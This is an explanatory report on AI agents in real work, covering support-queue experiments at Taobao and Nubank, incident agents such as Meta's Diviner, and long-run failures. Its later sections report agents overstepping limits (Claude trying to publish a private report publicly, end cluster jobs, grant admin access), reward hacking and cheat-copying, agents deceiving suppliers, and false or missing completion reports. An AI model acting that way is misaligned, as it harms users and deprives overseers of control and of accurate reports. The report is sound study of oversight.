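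Amazon blames a person who had set up access permissions incorrectly, and argues that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It says the event briefly interrupted one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon also told CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts.

The two explanations are compatible, because an agent that chooses a destructive action can carry it out only if its permissions are too broad. After the interruption, Amazon made human peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

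In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that one of them blocked checkout, account access and prices for six hours. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, described plans to require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. A second Fortune article (2026) adds that an internal document had listed such changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss them.

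Amazon denies introducing a new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It says that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that only one involved AI. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon may have considered the requirement and then dropped it, which would fit both the email and the denial, but the public accounts don't show whether it did.

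Even if the rule existed, it would have been a blunt way to reduce risk, because it would have applied to a junior engineer's AI-assisted spelling correction but not to a senior engineer's AI-assisted change to the checkout. It would also have given more work to experienced reviewers, who were already the bottleneck at the company He and colleagues studied.

*Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported in November that Amazon had revised its expectations of software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. In December, Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, said in *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) that one engineer on her team may run as many as 50 agents at once. The team gives more scrutiny to decisions that would be harder to undo. It releases optional extensions quickly, but takes more care over how Kiro's memory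 works, because that is hard to change once customers rely on it.

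## Agents that work through ticket queues

Each request in a support queue is a ticket, such as a chat about a missing refund or an alarm from a failing server. Agents now close most of the tickets in some queues, but the results depend heavily on which tickets they get and when a person takes over. A software team can test a change before merging it and revert it afterwards, but support staff have no such test for a reply to a customer, who reads it at once and may leave without saying whether it helped.

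### From sorting to takeover

At Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, a simple rule-based chatbot first identifies a customer's problem and tries to solve it. If that fails, Taobao labels the chat as eligible or ineligible for an AI agent, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Eligible chats are about standard problems that have a written procedure. More than half of the chats the agent handled were about payments.

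Technical requests often lack the details needed to resolve them. *SiriusHelper* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant on one of Tencent's internal help desks that asks for missing details, such as an error log, before passing a request to a specialised agent.

An agent may also lack access to records that support staff can see. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) checked 8,680 factual claims in staff replies at T-Tech, a Russian technology company. The agent's sources fully supported only 74.8% of them. About half of the rest concerned missing or incomplete customer records, so an agent that copied the staff's answers would have been guessing.

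T-Tech also divides the work within each ticket between an agent and a person. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent at first only suggested important steps, and staff accepted or corrected them. They accepted 91.7% of suggestions to transfer a chat but only 50.8% of suggested messages. A second model learned from these responses to score each proposed step. The agent now takes an important step alone only if the score is high enough. Otherwise, a person takes that step and the agent then continues.

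An agent usually follows a procedure that the company originally wrote for staff. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, that helps people whose new card hasn't arrived. It looks up the tracking data, compares it with the expected date, asks about the address (whether the building has a concierge, for example) and offers a replacement if nothing else works.

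Two programs monitor Taobao's agent as it works. One looks for signs of frustration in the customer's wording, and the other checks whether the conversation has moved to a problem the agent can't handle. Either can escalate the chat to the worker who supervises it. The worker can also watch the chat and take over at any time.

An agent can also escalate a case itself, and Nubank's agents do so when they lack data or have low confidence in an answer. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats this as a choice between the cost of a mistake and the cost of a person's time. If p is the chance that the agent is right, escalating is cheaper when

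(1 - p) × cost of a mistake > cost of a person's time

Suppose a wrong refund decision costs a shop $40 and having a person review the ticket costs $4. The agent should escalate whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%. If it estimates that chance at 5% when it is really 20%, it will keep acting alone, at an average cost of $8 per ticket instead of $4. The paper found that language models judge their own accuracy badly and that some escalate much more readily than others. A company that changes its model should therefore test escalation again.

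When a person takes over from an AI agent, support software usually gives them the conversation so far. Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce pass on the full history, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that delivering this material shows only that the information arrived, since none of the three products is known to check whether the person understood it. Taobao's workers typically had about three chats open at once, so they had little time to read a long history.

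### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba tested its agent on 647 randomly selected support workers in August 2024. It used employee numbers to randomly assign 302 of them to supervise the agent from 15 to 31 August. These workers still handled ineligible chats themselves, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. Neither group used the agent in the first two weeks of the month, so Wang and colleagues could compare how much each group's results changed. This comparison removes the effects of fixed differences between workers and of events that affected everyone, such as a busy weekend.

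The data cover 680,676 chats, of which 39,432 (5.8%) were eligible for the agent. The average chat lasted nearly eight minutes, and 43% of customers contacted Taobao again about the same problem within seven days. Customers rated 17% of chats, giving an average of 3.57 out of 5.

| Effect of introducing the agent | Eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | -15% | -2% | -3% |
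| Repeat contact within seven days | +2.3 points* | +0.2 points* | +0.3 points* |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | -0.41 | +0.09 | +0.06* |

*Wang and colleagues' results, with durations converted from logarithms to percentages. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.*

These comparisons used random assignment, so they are good evidence that the agent caused the changes. It made eligible chats faster, but customers rated them lower. The higher ratings for other chats offset this in the overall average because those chats were 16 times as common.

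Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had little effect on repeat contact, but the evidence for this is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The uncertainty range for eligible chats runs from a fall of about 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 5.2. When the researchers repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The agent may well have left a few more customers in every hundred with an unsolved problem.

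### What happened to 100 chats

Of every 100 chats that Taobao's agent started, about 44 went to a worker because the problem was beyond the agent's abilities. Another nine went to a worker because a program detected frustration, and workers took over 12 on their own initiative. The agent finished the remaining 35 alone.

| How the chat went | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
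| Escalated for a technical reason | 44 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Escalated for frustration | 9 | 50% longer | 6.0 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| Taken over by the worker | 12 | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| Never escalated | 35 | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

*Differences from similar chats that workers handled without the agent, calculated from Wang and colleagues' results.*

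The outcomes in this table come from comparing matched chats, because researchers can't randomly assign customer frustration. Wang and colleagues paired each of 11,069 agent-handled chats with one that a worker in the other group had handled alone. The paired chats were similar in problem type, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, the customer's history and the worker's past performance.

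Matching on the first message can't account for what happened later. Some customers would have become frustrated with a person too, but the researchers couldn't identify such customers in the comparison group. The nine frustrated customers are therefore matched with a mixture of people, many of whom stayed calm, which probably makes the agent look worse in that row than it was. The 35 chats that were never escalated have the opposite bias, because they went smoothly enough to need no help.

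Customers nevertheless rated those 35 chats much lower than similar chats with a person, although these customers were no more likely to come back. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated. Because these chats were so common, they account for about two thirds of the total loss in ratings. Chats with frustrated customers had the largest drop per chat but account for less than a fifth of the loss. Better escalation would recover only part of the loss, and Taobao would also have to improve the chats that set off no alarm.

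Technical escalations took longer because the worker had to read what had happened before continuing, but customers were about as satisfied as if a person had handled the whole chat.

### Why late takeovers went badly

Frustration alerts tended to come late in a chat, after the customer's messages had become much more negative. Technical alerts and takeovers by workers came earlier. By a rough calculation, customers had exchanged about seven rounds of messages with the agent before a frustration alert and three before a technical one.

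Workers then put less effort into chats they took over after a frustration alert than into other chats they took over. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about 10, and took slightly longer to reply. Based on a language model's ratings of their messages, they also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions. They took the initiative in 44% of these chats, compared with about 57% of the others, but expressed about as much empathy.

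Wang and colleagues explain this as learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail. They also report that workers contributed only 43% of the message rounds in these chats, compared with 65% after technical escalations. The lower share is weaker evidence of low effort, because the agent had already used so many rounds and the number of rounds workers contributed fell by only about 6%.

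Pay may also have discouraged effort. Alibaba paid workers by volume for eligible chats, while for other chats it also paid a quality bonus. A worker who spent ten extra minutes calming an angry customer in an eligible chat earned nothing more for it. The missing bonus would matter most in difficult chats.

Stepping in early seems to help. In chats that workers took over on their own initiative, ratings fell by 0.52, compared with 0.93 after frustration alerts, and repeat contact may even have declined. But workers may have picked chats they thought they could save. The comparison of workers' effort has a similar weakness, since it uses simple averages for groups of chats that differed in other ways. A firmer test would randomly set the frustration alert to go off earlier in some chats than in others.

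An earlier alarm would probably also interrupt workers more often, and it would still miss unhappy customers who stay polite. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, examined 70,450 support conversations at an online fundraising platform. Among the rated conversations, negative wording identified only 30% of those with low ratings, and 71% of the conversations it flagged had good ratings. One customer thanked the support agent, then gave the lowest rating and called the process "too convoluted". Potteiger works for a company that sells a rival kind of analysis, but even that caught only 31% of the low ratings, with fewer false alarms. Both methods used the whole conversation, whereas a live alarm has only part of it.

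### Specialist supervisors or combined jobs

Alibaba's workers both supervised the agent and served customers themselves. A company could instead have specialists who only supervise, while other staff handle the remaining chats from start to finish. Specialists could watch more closely and might notice a frustrated customer sooner. But they would also spend their days with people the agent had already annoyed, which could be exhausting, and they might become less familiar with the problems customers bring.

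The combined job at Taobao helped workers focus on chats that were ineligible for the agent. When the agent did part of the work, they switched away from an ineligible chat less often and spent about six seconds less on other chats while it was open. Wang and colleagues think this extra attention explains why the ineligible chats became slightly faster and earned higher ratings. Splitting the job between specialists could lose that benefit, because the people serving customers would no longer supervise easier chats alongside the harder ones.

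The balance depends on how many chats the agent takes. If e is the eligible share, the results give

change in average rating = 0.091 × (1 - e) - 0.412 × e

When 5.8% of chats are eligible, as at Taobao, the formula predicts a rise of 0.06 in the average rating, close to the measured figure. The predicted change is zero at about 18%, and above that the average rating would fall. The formula assumes that both effects stay the same as the agent takes on more work, which is unlikely, but it shows why an arrangement that worked in a small trial may not work in a larger rollout.

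Wang and colleagues argue that neither arrangement is better in every respect. Their experiment included no specialist supervisors, so the advantages of specialists remain a prediction. A company could test both arrangements by assigning teams to them at random. Without such a test, the combined job is better supported for queues where the agent takes few chats, and specialists are more worth trying where frustrated customers are common or expensive to lose.

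### Support agents in 2026

Alibaba's agent dates from 2024, and newer ones are considerably better than the software they replace. Gupta and colleagues report live tests of five agents at Nubank. They scored satisfaction by asking customers, right after a contact, how likely they were to recommend the service. The self-service rate is the share of requests that end without involving an employee.

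| Nubank's agent | Satisfaction | Self-service rate | Satisfaction compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | -10 |
| Overdue debt | +40 | +2.9 | -23.6 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | -7.1 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | -1.1 |
| Explaining products | +12.3 | -1.5 | -6.2 |

*All figures are in points. The first two columns show changes from earlier automated support.*

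The card-delivery agent improved so much partly because its first version could only search help articles or transfer the customer. Later versions could look up a delivery and send a new card, which removed the most common reason customers needed a person. They also checked for customer frustration and escalated sooner.

Nubank compared its agents with older software, while Alibaba compared its agent with people, so these gains are compatible with Alibaba's results. Human experts still scored higher than Nubank's agents in all five areas. The true gap may be larger than the table shows, because the agents pass difficult cases to people, and those cases then count towards the human scores. The gap is widest for overdue debt, where customers are likely to be under stress and the agent has to work out repayment plans.

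Borovkov and colleagues compared customer support with and without an agent in a seven-day randomised test on about 15,500 customers per group. Staff spent an average of 139 seconds on each customer with the agent's help, 39% less than the 227 seconds they spent without it. Blind reviewers found no significant difference in how correctly the two groups' problems were handled. In another test, against support that already used a scripted chatbot, the saving was 16%. A company that replaces an existing bot is therefore likely to save less than 39%.

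Nubank used automated scoring of conversations to choose which versions of its agent to test on customers, and versions that scored better generally earned higher customer satisfaction. T-Tech found the opposite for one of its measures. A version trained to answer more like its staff won 74% of the decided comparisons with another version, but it closed 78.6% of conversations without a person, compared with 84.4% for the other version. Such scores are useful for rejecting bad versions, but a company needs a live test to find out whether they predict what customers do.

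### Closed tickets and solved problems

Companies often report how many tickets an agent closes without a person. In November 2026, Stoianov and colleagues published a randomised test of an agent that answers questions about T-Tech's referral bonuses. It closed 80.8% of about 17,700 conversations without a person, compared with 63.3% for the old bot. Yet 39.8% of its conversations led to another contact within five days.

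If both rates cover the same conversations, at least one in five closed without a person and was followed by another contact within five days. Between 41% and 60% must have closed without a person and had no further contact in that time, well below the 80.8% closure rate. Some customers who made contact again may have had a different problem, but the closure rate still overstates how many problems the agent solved.

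The agent still did better than the old bot, which had a repeat-contact rate of 42.7%. Its advantage shrank from 5.2 points after two days to 2.9 after five, so it apparently only delayed some repeat contacts. Reviewers found errors in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations and 25.9% of the old bot's. After the launch, they found errors in 12.07% of 13,615 conversations. Most of these errors were presumably minor, since only 0.7% of the conversations checked during the test had serious ones.

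A ticket can close without a solution. T-Tech's other system counts a session as automated if the customer doesn't reply within a time limit, and treats a later message as a new session. It therefore counts customers who gave up in irritation the same way as those who got what they needed. In simulated complaints, *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that customers tended to abandon weaker agents early, and that an agent could keep a customer talking for many turns without getting closer to a solution.

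Tracking repeat contact catches some of these failures but misses customers who give up and shop elsewhere. Ratings are also incomplete, because most customers don't leave one. Only 5.55% of the conversations in Potteiger's study had a rating.

Targets can make these measures less reliable. A company can raise its self-service rate by making human staff harder to reach. Gupta and colleagues point out that it can also raise satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated customers to human staff, though this lowers the self-service rate. Two agents with the same satisfaction score may therefore have handled very different tickets.

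The most direct check is whether the customer got what they wanted. A company can look up whether a refund reached the customer in the right amount, or whether a missing card arrived and the customer activated it. Some requests leave no record of the outcome, so reviewers would also need to read a random sample of closed tickets, including those with no complaint and no rating. Reporting these results alongside the closure rate would make it much harder to mistake abandoned requests for solved ones.

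### Technical help desks and incident queues

An advantage of technical queues over customer support is that staff can often confirm whether a fault has gone. Tencent introduced its assistant in September 2025. Over seven days, 33.5% of the questions it received ended without a ticket for staff. Shen and colleagues estimate that total tickets fell by about 20.8% after allowing for user growth. This is less than 33.5%, perhaps because people ask an assistant some questions they would never have filed as tickets. The estimate compares tickets before and after the assistant was introduced, so other changes at Tencent may have contributed to the fall.

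Tencent uses the tickets that still reach staff to find out why the assistant failed. It lists nine causes, such as missing knowledge or sending the request to the wrong agent, and estimates the likeliest from what staff did to solve the problem. Suppose missing knowledge causes 30% of escalations, and staff have to debug a program in 80% of those cases but in only 5% of the rest. The chance that an escalation that ended in debugging came from missing knowledge is then

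(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 87%

Above 80%, the system sends the ticket straight to the team responsible for that kind of failure. Below that, a person decides. The system also turns solved tickets into written procedures for the assistant to use next time. If several drafts from the same ticket conflict, it passes them to an expert.

Agents that investigate failures in live computer systems mostly advise engineers and leave the repair to them. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, tried one on 232 tickets at Amazon Web Services over 17 weeks. It usually commented within 36 seconds, and after engineers solved a problem it suggested improvements to their written instructions. Engineers praised its speed, but the study had no comparison group. The weekly average time to resolve an alarm ticket ranged from under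 a day to nearly 13 days, with no lasting downward trend.

Meta's Diviner is newer and much more widely used. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent has assisted with several thousand incidents. Among investigations that Meta could score, the agent found the exact cause in 45% and pointed engineers in a useful direction in 60%. It found the exact cause in 55% of hardware and network failures but only 25% of failures caused by experiments with new features, where it often lacked records of who had received which version.

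Incidents in which engineers used Diviner took about 52% less time to bring under control. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the incidents, staffing and monitoring may also have differed. Teams that hadn't written special instructions for the agent saw a reduction of only 0% to 10%. A fairer test compared Anthropic's Claude with and without Meta's surrounding software on the same past incidents. The software raised the score for finding the exact cause by 11 points and cut the average running time by about half.

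Part of that software controls what counts as evidence. If a search for error messages finds none, Diviner can treat the result as a sign that the suspected fault is absent, but only if the search ran correctly and didn't time out or lack permission. Without this rule, an agent could rule out the real cause because a database was too slow to respond, and send engineers to look elsewhere during an outage.

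Meta now also starts some investigations from early warning signs, before a problem is serious enough to alert engineers. The agent's findings then typically arrive about half an hour sooner. Ghosh and colleagues measured when the findings became available, but have not yet shown how much sooner engineers fix the problem as a result.

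## How agents go wrong over long runs

When any agent works for a long time, whether it is moving a database or running a shop, an early mistake can spoil much of the later work. Diviner's rule about failed searches guards against this problem.

### Small errors over many steps

If every step has to succeed and the steps are independent, the chance that a whole run succeeds is

P = r^n

where r is the reliability of each step and n is the number of steps. At 99% reliability, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, they all succeed about 90% of the time. Some runs are far longer than that. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run a simulated online business for a year, the longest run took 3,599 turns. For even a 50% chance of getting through that many turns without a mistake, an agent would need to be 99.98% reliable on each one.

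Neither the formula nor Metavert's twenty-step estimate accounts for mistakes that agents correct. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of them. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, the same as if the agent made a tenth as many errors and fixed none. The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Agents can also build on their mistakes. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake and 5% afterwards, because it is then working from something false. It still completes 37% of its 100-step runs without a mistake, the same as an agent whose error rate stays at 1%, but it averages about 2.5 mistakes per run instead of one. Two agents with the same success rate can therefore do very different amounts of damage when they fail.

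An agent that can complete a task some of the time can be much less reliable when it has to succeed on every attempt, according to results Zhu and Cai cite from τ-bench, a test built on service tasks. Long-running agents need that consistency because they handle the same kinds of tickets and alerts repeatedly.

### A simulated year in business

Several benchmarks from 2026 test persistence by having agents run a simulated business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine and has one simulated year to make money. It orders stock, sets prices and deals with refund demands, late deliveries and suppliers who may try to cheat it. Its score is its bank balance at the end.

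GPT-6 Astra led the Vending-Bench table in September with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which made less than the older Claude Opus 5 ($11,182). According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's average, though no person is reported to have earned that much.

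Newer models may recognise that they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in a vending-machine benchmark, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model remembered details from the benchmark's paper and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were part of the test. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. If suspicion made it cautious, its score is a poor predictor of how it would run a real business.

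Andon Labs has since had agents run real businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a business called Santa Picked Up that made four sales and lost $177. Many sound businesses would also lose money in their first 77 hours, so the trial is weak evidence about long-run errors.

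In *RetailBench* (2026), some agents could not keep a simulated shop running for the full 180 days. In their best runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 lasted all 180 days, Kimi-K2.6 lasted 130, and the others lasted 58 to 73. Typical runs were presumably worse. Even the two models that lasted did far worse than an idealised strategy.

### Lost context and drift

*MerchantBench* (2026) tracked what agents did in each month of a simulated year, because a final balance alone can't show whether an agent negotiated badly or lost track of what it was doing. Some agents did less and less in their stores and stopped following up on earlier decisions. In one run, an agent using Qwen3.7-Max decided on day 282 that the simulation would end on day 285. It stopped filling empty slots in its store with 83 days still to go, and corrected the error only after day 285 had passed.

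A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a long run the harness has to drop or summarise older material, and the agent loses any dropped fact it didn't write down. *YC-Bench* (2026) tests this by giving agents a simulated startup to run for a year while showing them only the last 20 turns and their own notes. An agent that doesn't record which clients are hostile will make the same costly mistake with them again.

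Notes can also be out of date. The DXRG agent kept trading under a deleted strategy because it still had that strategy in memory, so a larger context window would not have helped. An agent with ongoing work needs a record of when it wrote each note and where the information came from, so that it can recheck the source before acting.

Drift is a slower problem, in which the agent still has its instruction but its work gradually stops serving that instruction. Zhu and Cai give the example of debates among several agents, which can wander from the original problem as they go on.

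Drift can also happen when one agent delegates to another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the second agent receives its task as if the user had written it. Suppose a user asks for a list of duplicate files, but the lead agent decides to tidy up and tells a second agent to delete them. The second agent sees a clear order and cannot know that the user never asked for it. Comparing the task with the user's own words at the handover would catch this, but comparing each step only with the previous one would not.

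### Overreach

An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the user authorised in order to get the job done. This often happens when something blocks the obvious approach and the agent tries a broader one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three cases inside the company involving its own model, Claude. In each, an automated permission check blocked the action before it took effect.

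In the clearest example, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. That would have put the file online, but it would also have leaked the report.

In another case, during a long-running session, Claude tried to shut down processes in about 2,000 pods, the units a computing cluster uses to run software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic doesn't say what Claude was trying to achieve, so we don't know whether an obstacle prompted these actions.

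In the remaining case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. As far as Anthropic's description shows, nothing had prevented it from choosing a narrower role. An ordinary test would have missed the problem, because the person could have opened the bills. Only someone who compared the access granted with the access requested would have noticed it.

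Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges how much an action will affect. Its incident log includes an example of overeager behaviour, in which an agent that could not log in to a service began searching for other credentials it might use. An agent makes an honest mistake if it thinks a shared system is only for testing. Better information might prevent that mistake, but it would not stop an agent that already knows the credentials were meant for another purpose. Kiro's reported decision to delete and re-create its environment could have been either.

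Nobody has a reliable figure for how often overreach happens. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. It labels 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, and some have both labels. In about 79% of cases, users lost nothing or could recover what they lost, and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. An AI model did the labelling, and the complaints are unverified. People also rarely post about sessions that went well, so the collection is more useful for seeing what goes wrong than for estimating how often it does.

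### How often agents cheat

Cheating, or reward hacking, means satisfying the check on a task without doing what the check was meant to ensure. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). It counts an agent as cheating if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected.

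| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*Gray Swan's averages across the 25 scenarios, for nine of the 20 models.*

The small differences at the top may not mean much, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

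Even at the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, an agent on a standing task has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs, if the runs are independent. At 4.1%, it is almost certain to cheat at least once. These figures are probably too high for most queues, because everyday work may offer fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios.

### False reports of completion

An agent can also report that it has finished a job when it hasn't, or leave something important out of its report. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Deleting the file freed the space, so the job would have passed a check of the disk.

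The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lack of candour when it asked models about their cheating after its tests. Most did not admit to having done anything wrong. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all its tests of what models can do. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

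This is the best available evidence that agents' accounts of their own work can be false, but it concerns hidden cheating more than unfinished work. A false report can also come from an ordinary mistake. A support agent may write "your refund has been issued" when the payment system has only received the request. Asking the agent whether it is sure adds little, because its answer will probably rest on the same mistake. Zhu and Cai recommend comparing the system's actual state with the goal, which here means looking up the refund in the payment system.

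### Cheating that spreads among agents

Agents that can see one another's work may copy its faults. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

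Vaid found that 7% of agents working alone with GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid confirmed the effect by planting cheats in the records of other agents.

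| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

*Share of agents that cheated in Vaid's experiment, with 78 agents behind each figure.*

Luna cheated 44% of the time with no cheat in view, compared with 7% when working alone. Most of the difference is probably due to a sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among agents with no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated with this sentence and 4 of 68 without it. Many real instructions contain something similar, such as "the job is done when the tests pass".

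Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. These results may not hold for other Anthropic models or other tasks, since Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows how to pass the faulty test. When Vaid added a line saying an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

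Warnings worked much better before the shared record marked a cheat as accepted. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unmarked, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

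A long-running agent can learn to cheat from its own past work. When an accepted cheat appeared in the record as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on new problems, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting each job in a new conversation may therefore limit the spread of bad habits, but it also loses useful context.

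Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 other agents cheated, so one cheating agent does not always lead others to cheat.

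About 80% of the agents in the study used GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the tasks were programming problems that were impossible to complete honestly. Most real jobs can be done honestly, so cheating rates would probably be lower in ordinary work. The comparisons between labels are more widely useful, because the agents saw the same cheat each time and only its label changed.

### What a reviewer can see

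A person who checks only the finished work will catch some of these errors and miss others.

| Error | In the output | In the record of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that compound | Often visible once someone tests the result | The step where the trouble started |
| Lost or outdated context | Visible if the agent contradicts itself or repeats a mistake | Which notes the agent read, and how old they were |
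| Drift | Visible beside the original instruction, but easy to miss in any single result | Activity that tails off or changes purpose |
| False report of completion | Invisible in the report itself; visible if someone checks the refund or file | An action that failed or never took place |
| Overreach | Often invisible, because the requested result may be correct | Access, deletions or destinations that nobody asked for |
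| Cheating on a test | Invisible in the score; sometimes visible in the code | Attempts to change the test or the scoring |

Agents in Vending-Bench engaged in a good deal of misconduct that their final balances don't show. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, while GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. All of this could raise the balance, so an owner who looked only at profits might reward it.

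The record is only useful if someone examines it, and for a long run a program usually has to search it first. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from several sources, including 18 from METR's own tests. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

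## When agents stop to ask, and how people answer

A question asked in time can prevent overreach that a log would only reveal afterward. Some questions come from the model, which stops because it lacks information or the user's intent is unclear. Others are permission prompts, which the agent's software shows before certain actions whether or not the model would have stopped. Either kind helps only if the person thinks before answering, and people think much harder about some questions than others.

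### Why agents stop and why users interrupt

The fullest data come from Anthropic, which can follow whole sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026 and measures work in turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. By January 2026, one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. Three months earlier, that threshold was under 25 minutes.

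Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
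| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
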